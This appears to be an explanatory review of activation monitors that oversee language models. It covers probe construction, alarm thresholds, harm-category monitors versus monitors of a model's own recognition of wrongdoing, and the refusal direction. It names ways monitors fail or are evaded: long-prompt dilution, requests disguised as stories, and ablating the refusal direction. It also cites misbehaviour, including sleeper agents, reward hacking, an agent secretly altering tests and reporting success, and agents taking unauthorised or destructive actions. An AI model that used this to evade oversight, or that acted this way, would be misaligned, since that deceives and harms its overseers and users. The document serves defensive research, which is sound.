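# Should activation monitors detect categories of harm or the model's own recognition of wrongdoing?

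## What does an activation monitor read, and what can it look for?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally and raises an alarm when they match a pattern it was trained to find. Other tools for overseeing AI systems in use read the user's request, the model's answers and actions, or the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The internal numbers are part of that other evidence. Lindsey (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are worth reading because, as models grow more capable, more of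 their thinking may happen without appearing in the text.

Developers can build such a monitor to detect content on a human-written list of harms, such as weapons or cybercrime, or to detect the model's own internal sign that it is doing something it should not.

### Activations, layers and tokens

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at the word "bank" starts out the same in a sentence about fishing as in one about mortgages, but differs after a few layers. The model uses the last layer's list at the final token to predict the next token.

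The activations at one layer and one token are a list of numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a 500-token prompt produces 40,000 of these lists, each thousands of numbers long. Nobody assigned the numbers a meaning, but a monitor can use them to detect many properties of a text. This works because lists from texts with a given property tend to lie on one side of the space of possible lists, and lists from texts without it tend to lie on the other.

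An activation monitor rarely reads every layer of a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a single layer from the middle of Gemini. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of Llama's 80, which was selected by comparing layers on held-out data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that can join the activations from several layers into one long list.

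### Building a linear probe

The classifier is a probe, most commonly a linear one. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method, which is to run a labelled dataset through the model and fit a logistic regression to the activations of one layer.

Suppose the aim is to detect violent content. The builders collect some thousands of passages, and people mark each one 1 (violent) or 0 (not). The model reads every passage and the builders save its activations. Write h for one saved list of numbers. The probe consists of a second list of the same length, the weights w, and a single constant b. Its score is

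z = w·h + b

which means: multiply each number in h by its weight, add up the products, then add b. With three numbers in place of thousands, let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1. Under the convention in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a score above zero marks the unwanted property, so this token counts as violent.

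Fitting the probe means finding good values for w and b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns a score z into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that the passage is violent; a score of 1 becomes 0.73. The penalty for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. For a score of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the passage is violent and 1.31 if it is harmless. An optimiser adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the total penalty over all the examples stops falling.

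There is a shortcut that needs no optimiser. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

w = (mean of positives) − (mean of negatives)

The result is a difference-in-means direction, and b is set so that the score is zero halfway between the two averages. Unlike logistic regression, this method cannot learn to discount numbers that vary a lot for irrelevant reasons, but it works from very few examples and is less likely to fit quirks of the dataset. Anthropic used a single pair of examples to build a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers followed the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" once with "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the activations as their detector.

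Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the only extra step is running the probe, whereas a second language model that reads every exchange could double the computation. Some builders replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which allows a curved boundary and still adds little computation.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. In an example from Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a teaching text on interpretability, a model reads "This movie was terrible" and a probe on 768 numbers from layer 8 returns "negative sentiment" with 98% confidence. The layer therefore holds information about sentiment that a weighted sum can extract. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and seeing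 whether the behaviour changes. This limit matters more when the property is the model's recognition of its own wrongdoing, because the point of such a probe is to detect something about the model and not merely about the text.

### From token scores to an alarm

A probe scores each token, but an alarm applies to a whole exchange, so the builders have to combine the scores. Averaging them can miss a short dangerous passage in a long text. Suppose that in a document of 10,000 tokens, 50 consecutive tokens contain a dangerous instruction and score 4 each, while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.98, which doesn't trigger an alarm. The maximum, 4, would trigger one, but using the maximum also lets a single odd token in a harmless text set off an alarm. A rolling average is a compromise between the two. With a window of ten tokens, it still reaches 4 within the instruction, but a stray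 token scoring 4 among neighbours at −1 brings it only to −0.5. Other probes use only the last token, or learn from the data which tokens to weight more heavily.

The system then compares the pooled score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the system blocks the answer, pauses the agent or sends the exchange for a closer check. The threshold is set separately from the probe, and lowering it catches more harmful cases but also disrupts more innocent users. A threshold that works in one setting may not work well in another, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) advises anyone who deploys a harm probe to reset the threshold and measure false alarms on their own data.

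Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold: the catch rate, which is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither means much without the other, because a monitor that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%.

Papers often report a third figure, the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one. If three bad cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

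A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 2% of harmless cases score above every harmful one and the other 98% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate catches no harmful cases, because every case above it is harmless. The catch rate at a low, stated false-alarm rate is therefore usually more informative than the AUROC.

The rarer the harm, the lower that rate has to be. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor has a 95% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The monitor flags 95 bad exchanges and about 10,000 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At three minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 500 hours to find the 95. For half the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

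McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a probe with too many false alarms can still serve as a first filter, provided its alarms trigger further analysis rather than direct action against the user. If a second check clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the true ones, roughly 100 false and 90 true alarms remain, which a human team could handle. This estimate assumes that the two checks make errors independently, but they may well fail on the same unusual prompts.

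### Two targets and two dangers

The training method is the same whatever the labels record. Training on film reviews labeled by sentiment, for example, produces a sentiment detector. Developers can therefore choose what a monitor looks for, and the two targets that matter here are categories of harm and the model's own recognition of wrongdoing.

A category monitor learns to detect the harms on an external list, such as OpenAI's moderation categories. Tillman and Mossing worked with 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for categories such as harassment and violence. Because the target is defined in writing, people can argue about the definition, revise it and check the monitor against it.

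A recognition monitor is meant to fire when the model itself represents what it is doing as wrong or disallowed. Here, "represents" means only that the activations differ consistently between conduct the model treats as disallowed and conduct it treats as fine. It does not imply feelings or conscious belief. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the signal is real but keeps the word "know" in quotation marks. Goodfire uses "reward hacking" to mean meeting a task's measure of success without doing what the task was for, for instance by stealing the answer key.

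Annotators can't identify a model's internal state just by reading text, so people building a recognition monitor have to construct a contrast that should elicit it. Anthropic's yes-or-no question is one such contrast. Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples and took the difference in mean activations. Because people still write the examples, a probe trained on cheating code and honest code might learn the model's recognition of cheating, or it might learn what cheating code looks like, which would make it a category monitor.

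Monitoring for categories of harm and monitoring for the model's own recognition of wrongdoing address different dangers. Misuse is harm that a user tries to cause with the model's help. Kramár and colleagues describe misuse mitigations as techniques that stop malicious users from using a frontier model to carry out cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They turn to monitoring because training a model to refuse is not robust enough. This kind of harm has a subject matter, so a list of categories suits it, and companies already run category probes in production.

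Misalignment is bad conduct that originates in the model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes do not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several of these incidents, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The company blames its own operational security, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Such conduct can involve any subject, so a list of forbidden topics cannot identify it. For example, whether editing a file is misconduct depends on what the agent had permission to edit. The model has both the instruction and the action in its context, so its own recognition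 of wrongdoing looks promising to monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at the first layer of the company's defences.

A recognition monitor may also catch misuse when the model recognizes the harmful purpose behind a request, and a category monitor may also catch a misaligned agent that starts hacking.

### Why the label and the internal state come apart

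People label a passage according to a written policy, but the model's internal state depends on everything in its context. If a signed authorisation appears 5,000 tokens before malicious code, the code keeps its label, while the model's assessment of the job may change completely.

A probe can also learn something other than what its labels were meant to capture. Training favors any feature that separates the two sets of examples, and vocabulary is often enough. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* concludes that harm probes go only partly beyond the wording of a prompt and often flag benign prompts that sound harmful.

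A monitor that looks for the model's own recognition of wrongdoing can also fail when the model misjudges what it is doing. The model may not notice a harm, or an over-cautious model's activations may signal wrongdoing while it helps with a crime novel. The model may also have come to treat a harmful act as justified. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that hostile behavior produces no inner conflict when it is consistent with the model's own representations, so a probe for such conflict has nothing to detect.

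### Four cases

Four invented cases make the differences concrete.

- **The disguised weapons request.** A user wraps a request for help with a weapon in an innocent-looking story. The model's activations register what the request is really for, and the model answers anyway.
- **The altered tests.** A coding agent cannot get its program to pass the tests, so it secretly changes the tests and reports success.
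- **The malware analysis.** A security team that is responding to a break-in, with full authority to do so, asks the model to explain how the attackers' program works.
- **The persuaded model.** An agent keeps a charity's records. A run of messages convinces it that the trustees are corrupt and that deleting the records is the right thing to do, and it deletes them. The trustees are honest.

The table shows what a perfect monitor of each kind should do.

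| | The model regards the act as wrong | The model does not regard the act as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Content on the harm list** | *Disguised weapons request.* Category monitor: alarm, correct. Recognition monitor: alarm, correct. | *Malware analysis.* Category monitor: alarm, false. Recognition monitor: silence, correct. |
| **Content not on the list** | *Altered tests.* Category monitor: silence, a miss. Recognition monitor: alarm, correct. | *Persuaded model.* Category monitor: silence, a miss. Recognition monitor: silence, a miss. |

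Some of these placements could easily change. If the disguise had fooled the model as well as avoiding a refusal, the weapons request would move one cell to the right, and only the category monitor would catch it.

The malware case assumes a list that covers malware in general. A finer list could exempt defensive work, but Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cyber requests look very similar to common and valuable defensive ones, so it is hard to tell from the text which requests to exempt. The recognition monitor has a related weakness. It is correct not to flag the team only because the team really has authority. If an attacker falsely claimed the same authority and the model believed the claim, the monitor would not flag the attacker either.

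Both monitors miss the persuaded model's act because the model no longer recognizes deleting the records as wrong, and deleting records is an ordinary office task that isn't on any list of harms. If the messages had persuaded the model to help with a weapon, the category monitor should still have flagged it, since its label doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes the act as wrong.

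## How well do monitors trained on categories of harm work?

AI companies already run category monitors on live traffic, so there are measurements of how much compute they use and how often they interrupt users. The best monitors do well on the harms they were built to detect, but they are less accurate on legitimate work about the same subjects and offer no protection against bad conduct outside their categories.

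### Writing the list and labelling examples

Developers build a category monitor from a written description of the harms it should detect. Anthropic uses a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from which a language model generates example exchanges for training. Developers can also use a public taxonomy. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) used two, BeaverTails, with 14 categories of harm, and AEGIS 2.0, with 12. It merged the categories into a single harmful-or-harmless label and trained a small neural network on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

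The probes' results are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful examples caught with the share of alarms that are real; a perfect monitor gets 100%. The probes scored 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. Separate moderation models more than 500 times the probe's size scored between 77% and 82% on these datasets. On a third dataset, WildJailbreak, the probe reached 99%, but only on plainly worded requests, because the researchers had left out the disguised ones. Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the examples were.

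Expert labels are expensive, and a capable model can often classify passages without them if asked directly whether a passage contains, say, violence. To find out how many labels a probe needs to do better, Tillman and Mossing compared yes-or-no answers from a version of GPT-4o with probes trained on increasing numbers of OpenAI's expert-labelled passages. The model's answers were hard to beat when labels were few, but every main type of probe they tried could do better with enough labels. The full training sets held only about 600 positive passages for harassment and 900 for violence, so hundreds of positive passages seem to be enough.

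A hybrid of prompting and probing needed the fewest labels. The system adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and the probe reads the activations at the last token, just before the model answers. The hybrid also held up relatively well when Tillman and Mossing trained it on English passages and tested it on other languages. However, it loses much of the compute advantage that makes probes attractive, because the model has to process the passage a second time.

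### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Each label covers a whole exchange, but a monitor that can interrupt an answer has to decide at every token. Much of the design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with this mismatch. Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all layers at the current token into one list and computes their weighted sum. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

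During training, the builders average z over the last 16 tokens so that stray tokens don't set off alarms. Much shorter and much longer windows both did worse. In use, they switch to an exponential moving average, which mixes a fixed fraction of the newest score with the old average at each token, so the system has to store only one number.

Harmless openings are a harder problem. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same chemistry homework question, and only one of them goes on to ask about a weapon. The labels differ, so ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout an opening that is harmless in both. Anthropic's solution is to weight the penalty at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates that position:

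weight at position t = e^(z at t) / (sum of e^z over all positions)

where z is now the averaged score. Take an exchange with only three positions and scores of −3, −3 and 3. The weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. If the exchange is harmful, the penalties at the three positions are 3.05, 3.05 and 0.05. Their weighted sum is 0.06, whereas a plain average would be 2.05, so the probe loses almost nothing by rating the opening harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the same scores cost 3.03 instead of 1.05, because nearly all the weight falls on the one false alarm. That severity makes sense in a system where one alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

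The drawback is that a few high-scoring stretches can decide the result. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), including two of the Anthropic researchers behind the original probes, found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that sensitive biological terms still set off false alarms in innocent exchanges. The training set already contained plenty of benign biology, so adding more data was not an obvious fix. Instead, they changed the training so that the eight highest-scoring windows count together, and added a penalty for uneven scores in benign exchanges. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the catch rate rose by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. The baseline's AUROC was already 0.974, so a high AUROC can hide substantial room for improvement. The gain was small on general high-stakes conversations.

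### Escalation, cost and refusals

When the score from Anthropic's probe crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned as a classifier, rather than refusing on the probe's score alone. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Including the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier agree with each other less than two classifiers do, so each can correct some of the other's errors. The classifier's score is also useful because the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did.

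In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably real attacks, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic.

The system saves compute because a probe needs very little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Almost all of the system's compute therefore goes to the escalated exchanges. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that runs on every exchange, and about an eighth as much as a two-stage system with a small language model in place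 of the probe.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it reported for its first such system. But a later version of that older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two intermediate designs without probes refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe mainly made the system cheaper to run, apparently without reducing protection. People whom Anthropic paid to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than for the other designs.

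### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues found that probes that work on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. Anthropic's offline comparisons of probes stopped at 20,000 tokens, while Gemini accepts about a million.

The team built its monitor for cyberattacks and applied it to users' prompts, not to the model's answers. Security experts labelled short requests as attacks or as "hard negatives", which are benign questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened. The training set also included ordinary traffic and synthetic conversations of several turns. To choose a threshold, the team weighted the error rates: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The team was willing to accept some disruption to security professionals to avoid disrupting everyone else.

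The long-prompt test placed short attack requests inside code repositories, in prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, because averaging dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage in a long text.

Attention probes still missed 88% of the long attacks, though they were expected to do better because they learn which tokens deserve more weight. Suppose a request is 100 tokens long, and the probe gives each of its tokens 400 times the weight of each token of the harmless code around it. Among 900 tokens of code, the request gets 98% of the total weight. Among 900,000, it gets about 4%, and the code again outweighs it.

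Taking a maximum avoids this dilution. The team's MultiMax probe scores each token in several ways, finds the highest score in the prompt for each way, and adds those scores up. But in a prompt with a million tokens, any one of them can cause a false alarm. The team got better results with a compromise, which computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages. The table gives the error rates.

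| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | False alarms on benign security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
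| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it was 22 times as expensive because their activations don't fit in the chips' fast memory. The ten-token design does nearly as well after training only on shorter prompts. Kramár and colleagues then combined this design with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system lets prompts with very low probe scores through, raises an alarm for those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a combination can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide.

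Monitors also face distribution shifts other than length. The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that build up over several turns and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 14% and 21%. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but the researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### One broad category in place of a list

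McKenzie and colleagues tried to avoid a detailed list of harms. Their probe is meant to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. These include both requests for help with a crime and patients' questions about medication. An alarm therefore means that an exchange deserves a closer look, and doesn't imply that anyone is doing wrong.

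GPT-4o wrote the training data. Its first attempts relied on words that gave away the label, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. They tested the probe on six other datasets, including medical transcripts, mental-health conversations and requests to AI systems that use software tools.

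The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models that require about a million times as much computation. That is impressive for a probe trained only on synthetic text. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model detected 55%. Both percentages may overstate performance, because the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test sets as well.

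Some of the probe's mistakes look like keyword matching. It flagged a message about someone who used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also miss requests that described bad conduct in ethical-sounding language, such as advice on "responsible money laundering". Just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the monitor would run were enough to improve it noticeably.

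### Rules built from smaller elements

A broad category tends to include harmless material. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead splits harms into small parts that a developer can combine. It defines 23 of these parts, called cognitive elements, such as making a threat, discussing taxation, posing as a human and telling the user to click something.

For each element, a language model wrote about 300 short examples. The researchers asked the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the element, recorded its activations, and trained one small network to detect all 23 elements. A developer then combines the elements into rules with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for phishing fires if the model is creating content and that content tells someone to click, asks them to provide something, or deals with personal information. The rule for scams that impersonate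 a tax office requires both the threat and taxation elements. By default, a rule's elements can appear in different parts of the conversation.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, an open model, against benign conversations on closely related topics. An ordinary classifier with one label per category wrongly flagged 35% of the benign conversations related to phishing and 7% across all nine categories. The rules brought both figures close to zero, achieved an average AUROC of 0.99, and added less than 1% to the model's running time.

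The rules did worse on ordinary chat than on deliberately difficult examples. They raised false alarms in 8.8% of cases on UltraChat, a public collection of everyday conversations. One plausible reason for this odd result is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the nine test sets, so the detector may have been more accurate on text in that style. A false alarm rate of 8.8% is too high for a monitor that interrupts people on its own.

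### Legitimate requests on the same subject

The malware analysis from the four cases is hard for a category monitor because defenders and attackers talk about the same program. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measures this difficulty using 450 pairs of requests. Each pair has one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic and in similar form. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed every one. The main test set has 70 pairs.

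Schwarz trained difference-in-means probes on five open models, using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 everyday harmless ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on fresh requests of the same broad kind, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. On those pairs, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but blocked 48 to 69 of the 70 legitimate ones.

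The same thresholds had blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest, a standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A developer who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that false alarms were rare. But false alarm rates vary widely between sets of harmless prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that its harm probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set.

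Within a pair, the probes still scored the harmful request higher 83% to 93% of the time. But a monitor has to use one threshold for all requests. Suppose a pair about malware scores 9 for the harmful request and 7 for the legitimate one, while a pair about fraud scores 6 and 4. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the legitimate malware request. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. More flexible classifiers trained on the same 200 requests blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

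Better training data helps considerably. On three of the models, probes trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.98 or more on pairs they hadn't seen. This doesn't prove that they had learned to recognise harmful purposes, because a classifier that only looks at words reached about 0.95 after the same training. The way the pairs came about may have left verbal clues in them. (Whether a harm probe responds to the request or to the model's own move towards refusing is a separate question.)

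Schwarz's worst figures don't represent the error rates of commercial monitors, because his probes were trained on 200 requests, with no benign look-alikes among them. Google's ten-token probe, whose training data included benign security questions, flagged 6.7% of such questions in testing and missed 8.6% of short attacks. These error rates are far lower than Schwarz's worst, but a security analyst would still trigger a false alarm with about one question in fifteen.

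Some of the remaining error doesn't come from training. If the incident-response team and the attackers send the same words, a probe that reads only the activations from those words can't tell them apart. Schwarz suggests using authenticated evidence of the user's role and authorisation, together with rate limits and human review. For example, a service could use information that the activations don't contain by setting different thresholds for verified security teams.

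### Conduct that nobody listed

The coding agent that secretly altered its tests has activations about file edits and test results, and so does an agent repairing a faulty test at its user's request. A probe for weapons or cyberattacks is unlikely to fire on either agent.

The developers could add a category for tampering with tests. They would then need examples of tampering and of honest test repair, and telling the two apart often depends on what the agent's instructions allowed. Even a good probe for tampering would cover only one way to cheat. Another agent might leave the tests alone and write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

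Kramár and colleagues generated test attacks on their monitors with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly revises a program to raise its score. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes favoured prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. The team corrected the scoring after they noticed, and they report that such surprises were common. Few people drawing up a list of harms would have included this shortcut. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor and collect data for each, and that they will have blind spots wherever they overlook one.

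Defenders of lists can argue that a list is easy to extend. Rozenfeld and colleagues built a tool that takes a description of a policy and produces the elements, the rules and the training examples. With no manual work, it caught 97% of the cases in a benchmark of politically risky requests. Besides traditional subjects such as weapons, categories can cover misconduct in the model's own answers, once someone has described it. In another test, a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice. A rule that combined building trust with healthcare caught 73% of these conversations, while GPT-4, reading the text, caught 24%.

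Outsiders can also inspect a written list, which they can't do with a model's private sense of right and wrong. For example, the elections rule in *GAVEL* fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, so as written it covers neutral voter guides as well as propaganda. Anyone who reads the rule can see this and object before the system blocks any users. When a rule does fire, the system can show which elements it detected and in which words, which gives users something specific to dispute in an appeal.

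These advantages may be decisive for a company that has to justify a refusal to a customer or a regulator. But adding monitors also adds false alarms. If each of 50 monitors has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, together they flag nearly 5% of harmless exchanges. A second-stage classifier can filter out most of these false alarms, though running it takes extra compute.

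A harder problem to fix is that someone has to imagine a harm, or see it happen, before adding it to the list of categories. This matters less for weapons and familiar cyberattacks, because experts can say in advance what to look for. But an agent with access to a company's files and servers can do damage in ways nobody has described yet, and a category monitor would probably miss the first case.

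## Does a harm probe read the request or the model's own decision?

A monitor that detected the model's own sense that a request is harmful would not need anyone to list the harm first. Chat models are a natural place to look for such a signal because developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and a model must tell harmful requests from harmless ones before it can refuse the right ones.

But between reading a request and replying, a chat model both judges whether the request is harmful and decides whether to refuse. The judgment and the decision usually agree, so a probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could be reading either. They differ for the disguised weapons request, which the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway. A probe would flag that request if it reads the judgment, but not if it reads the decision.

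### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, located the decision to refuse in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the template tokens, a few fixed tokens that software adds after every request to mark its end and open the model's reply. For each layer and template token, they took the difference between the two sets' mean activations as a candidate direction. They then kept the candidate with the most effect on refusals.

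Removing this direction from a model's activations mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the models use the direction to refuse, which a probe alone could not have shown.

Refusal has since turned out to be more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing because a request is unsafe or too vague, and found that the directions differ. But steering a model along any of them has much the same effect, so they seem to share a core component.

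Because the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, people have also used it to detect harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that this confuses two signals, harmfulness and refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the reply. The model has read the whole request by both points. The researchers first found where the activations lie for two ordinary groups, harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. Then they looked at the model's mistakes.

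At the end of the request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly answered a harmful request or wrongly refused a harmless one. At the last template token, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. The model therefore seemed to represent its judgment of harm at the end of the request and its decision about whether to answer at the last template token.

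Zhao and colleagues also tested this by intervention. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction from the end of the request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

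The "Certainly" result is good evidence, because a push towards refusing should not produce an eager "yes". The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence. A reader of the post presenting *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that a model that was truly refusing would not answer the question at all. Zhao replied that the refusal direction may bring out words with a negative meaning, depending on the context. In that case, the model might have answered "No" even if its assessment of the request had changed.

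*HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families, with the harmfulness and refusal directions diverging in certain layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are mostly late layers.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a monitor called Latent Guard. The builders average the activations of about 100 harmful requests at each layer, and do the same for 100 harmless ones. For a new request with activations h, the score at one layer is

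cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If h has a cosine of 0.62 with the harmful average and 0.55 with the harmless one, the difference for that layer is +0.07. Latent Guard averages these differences over all layers and flags the request if the result is zero or more.

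The researchers hoped to catch requests that the model recognises as harmful but answers, and to clear harmless ones that it refuses by mistake. In early results on Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get an answer, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. The signal barely changed when the researchers retrained a model to accept harmful instructions.

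### Testing whether a score follows the decision

If Latent Guard works as intended, its score should not follow the model's own refusals, and it should catch harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested both predictions on 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2. They compared 38 "readers", each using one of the two token positions and one training set. The readers included versions of Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions.

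They treat any such score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × decision + noise

A monitor is "faithful" to the extent that the judgment dominates its score. Nobody can recover a and b from the scores alone, because the model bases its judgment and its decision on many of the same features of the request. Detection accuracy doesn't separate the two either, because a well-trained model refuses most plainly harmful requests, so both signals look accurate.

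The researchers instead used the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Compute how well the score from A's activations predicts A's refusals on those prompts, as an AUROC, and do the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

Π = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

Suppose A and B disagree on four prompts.

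| Prompt | Refused by | Score if both models give the same one | Score from A, if each follows its own decision | Score from B, if each follows its own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

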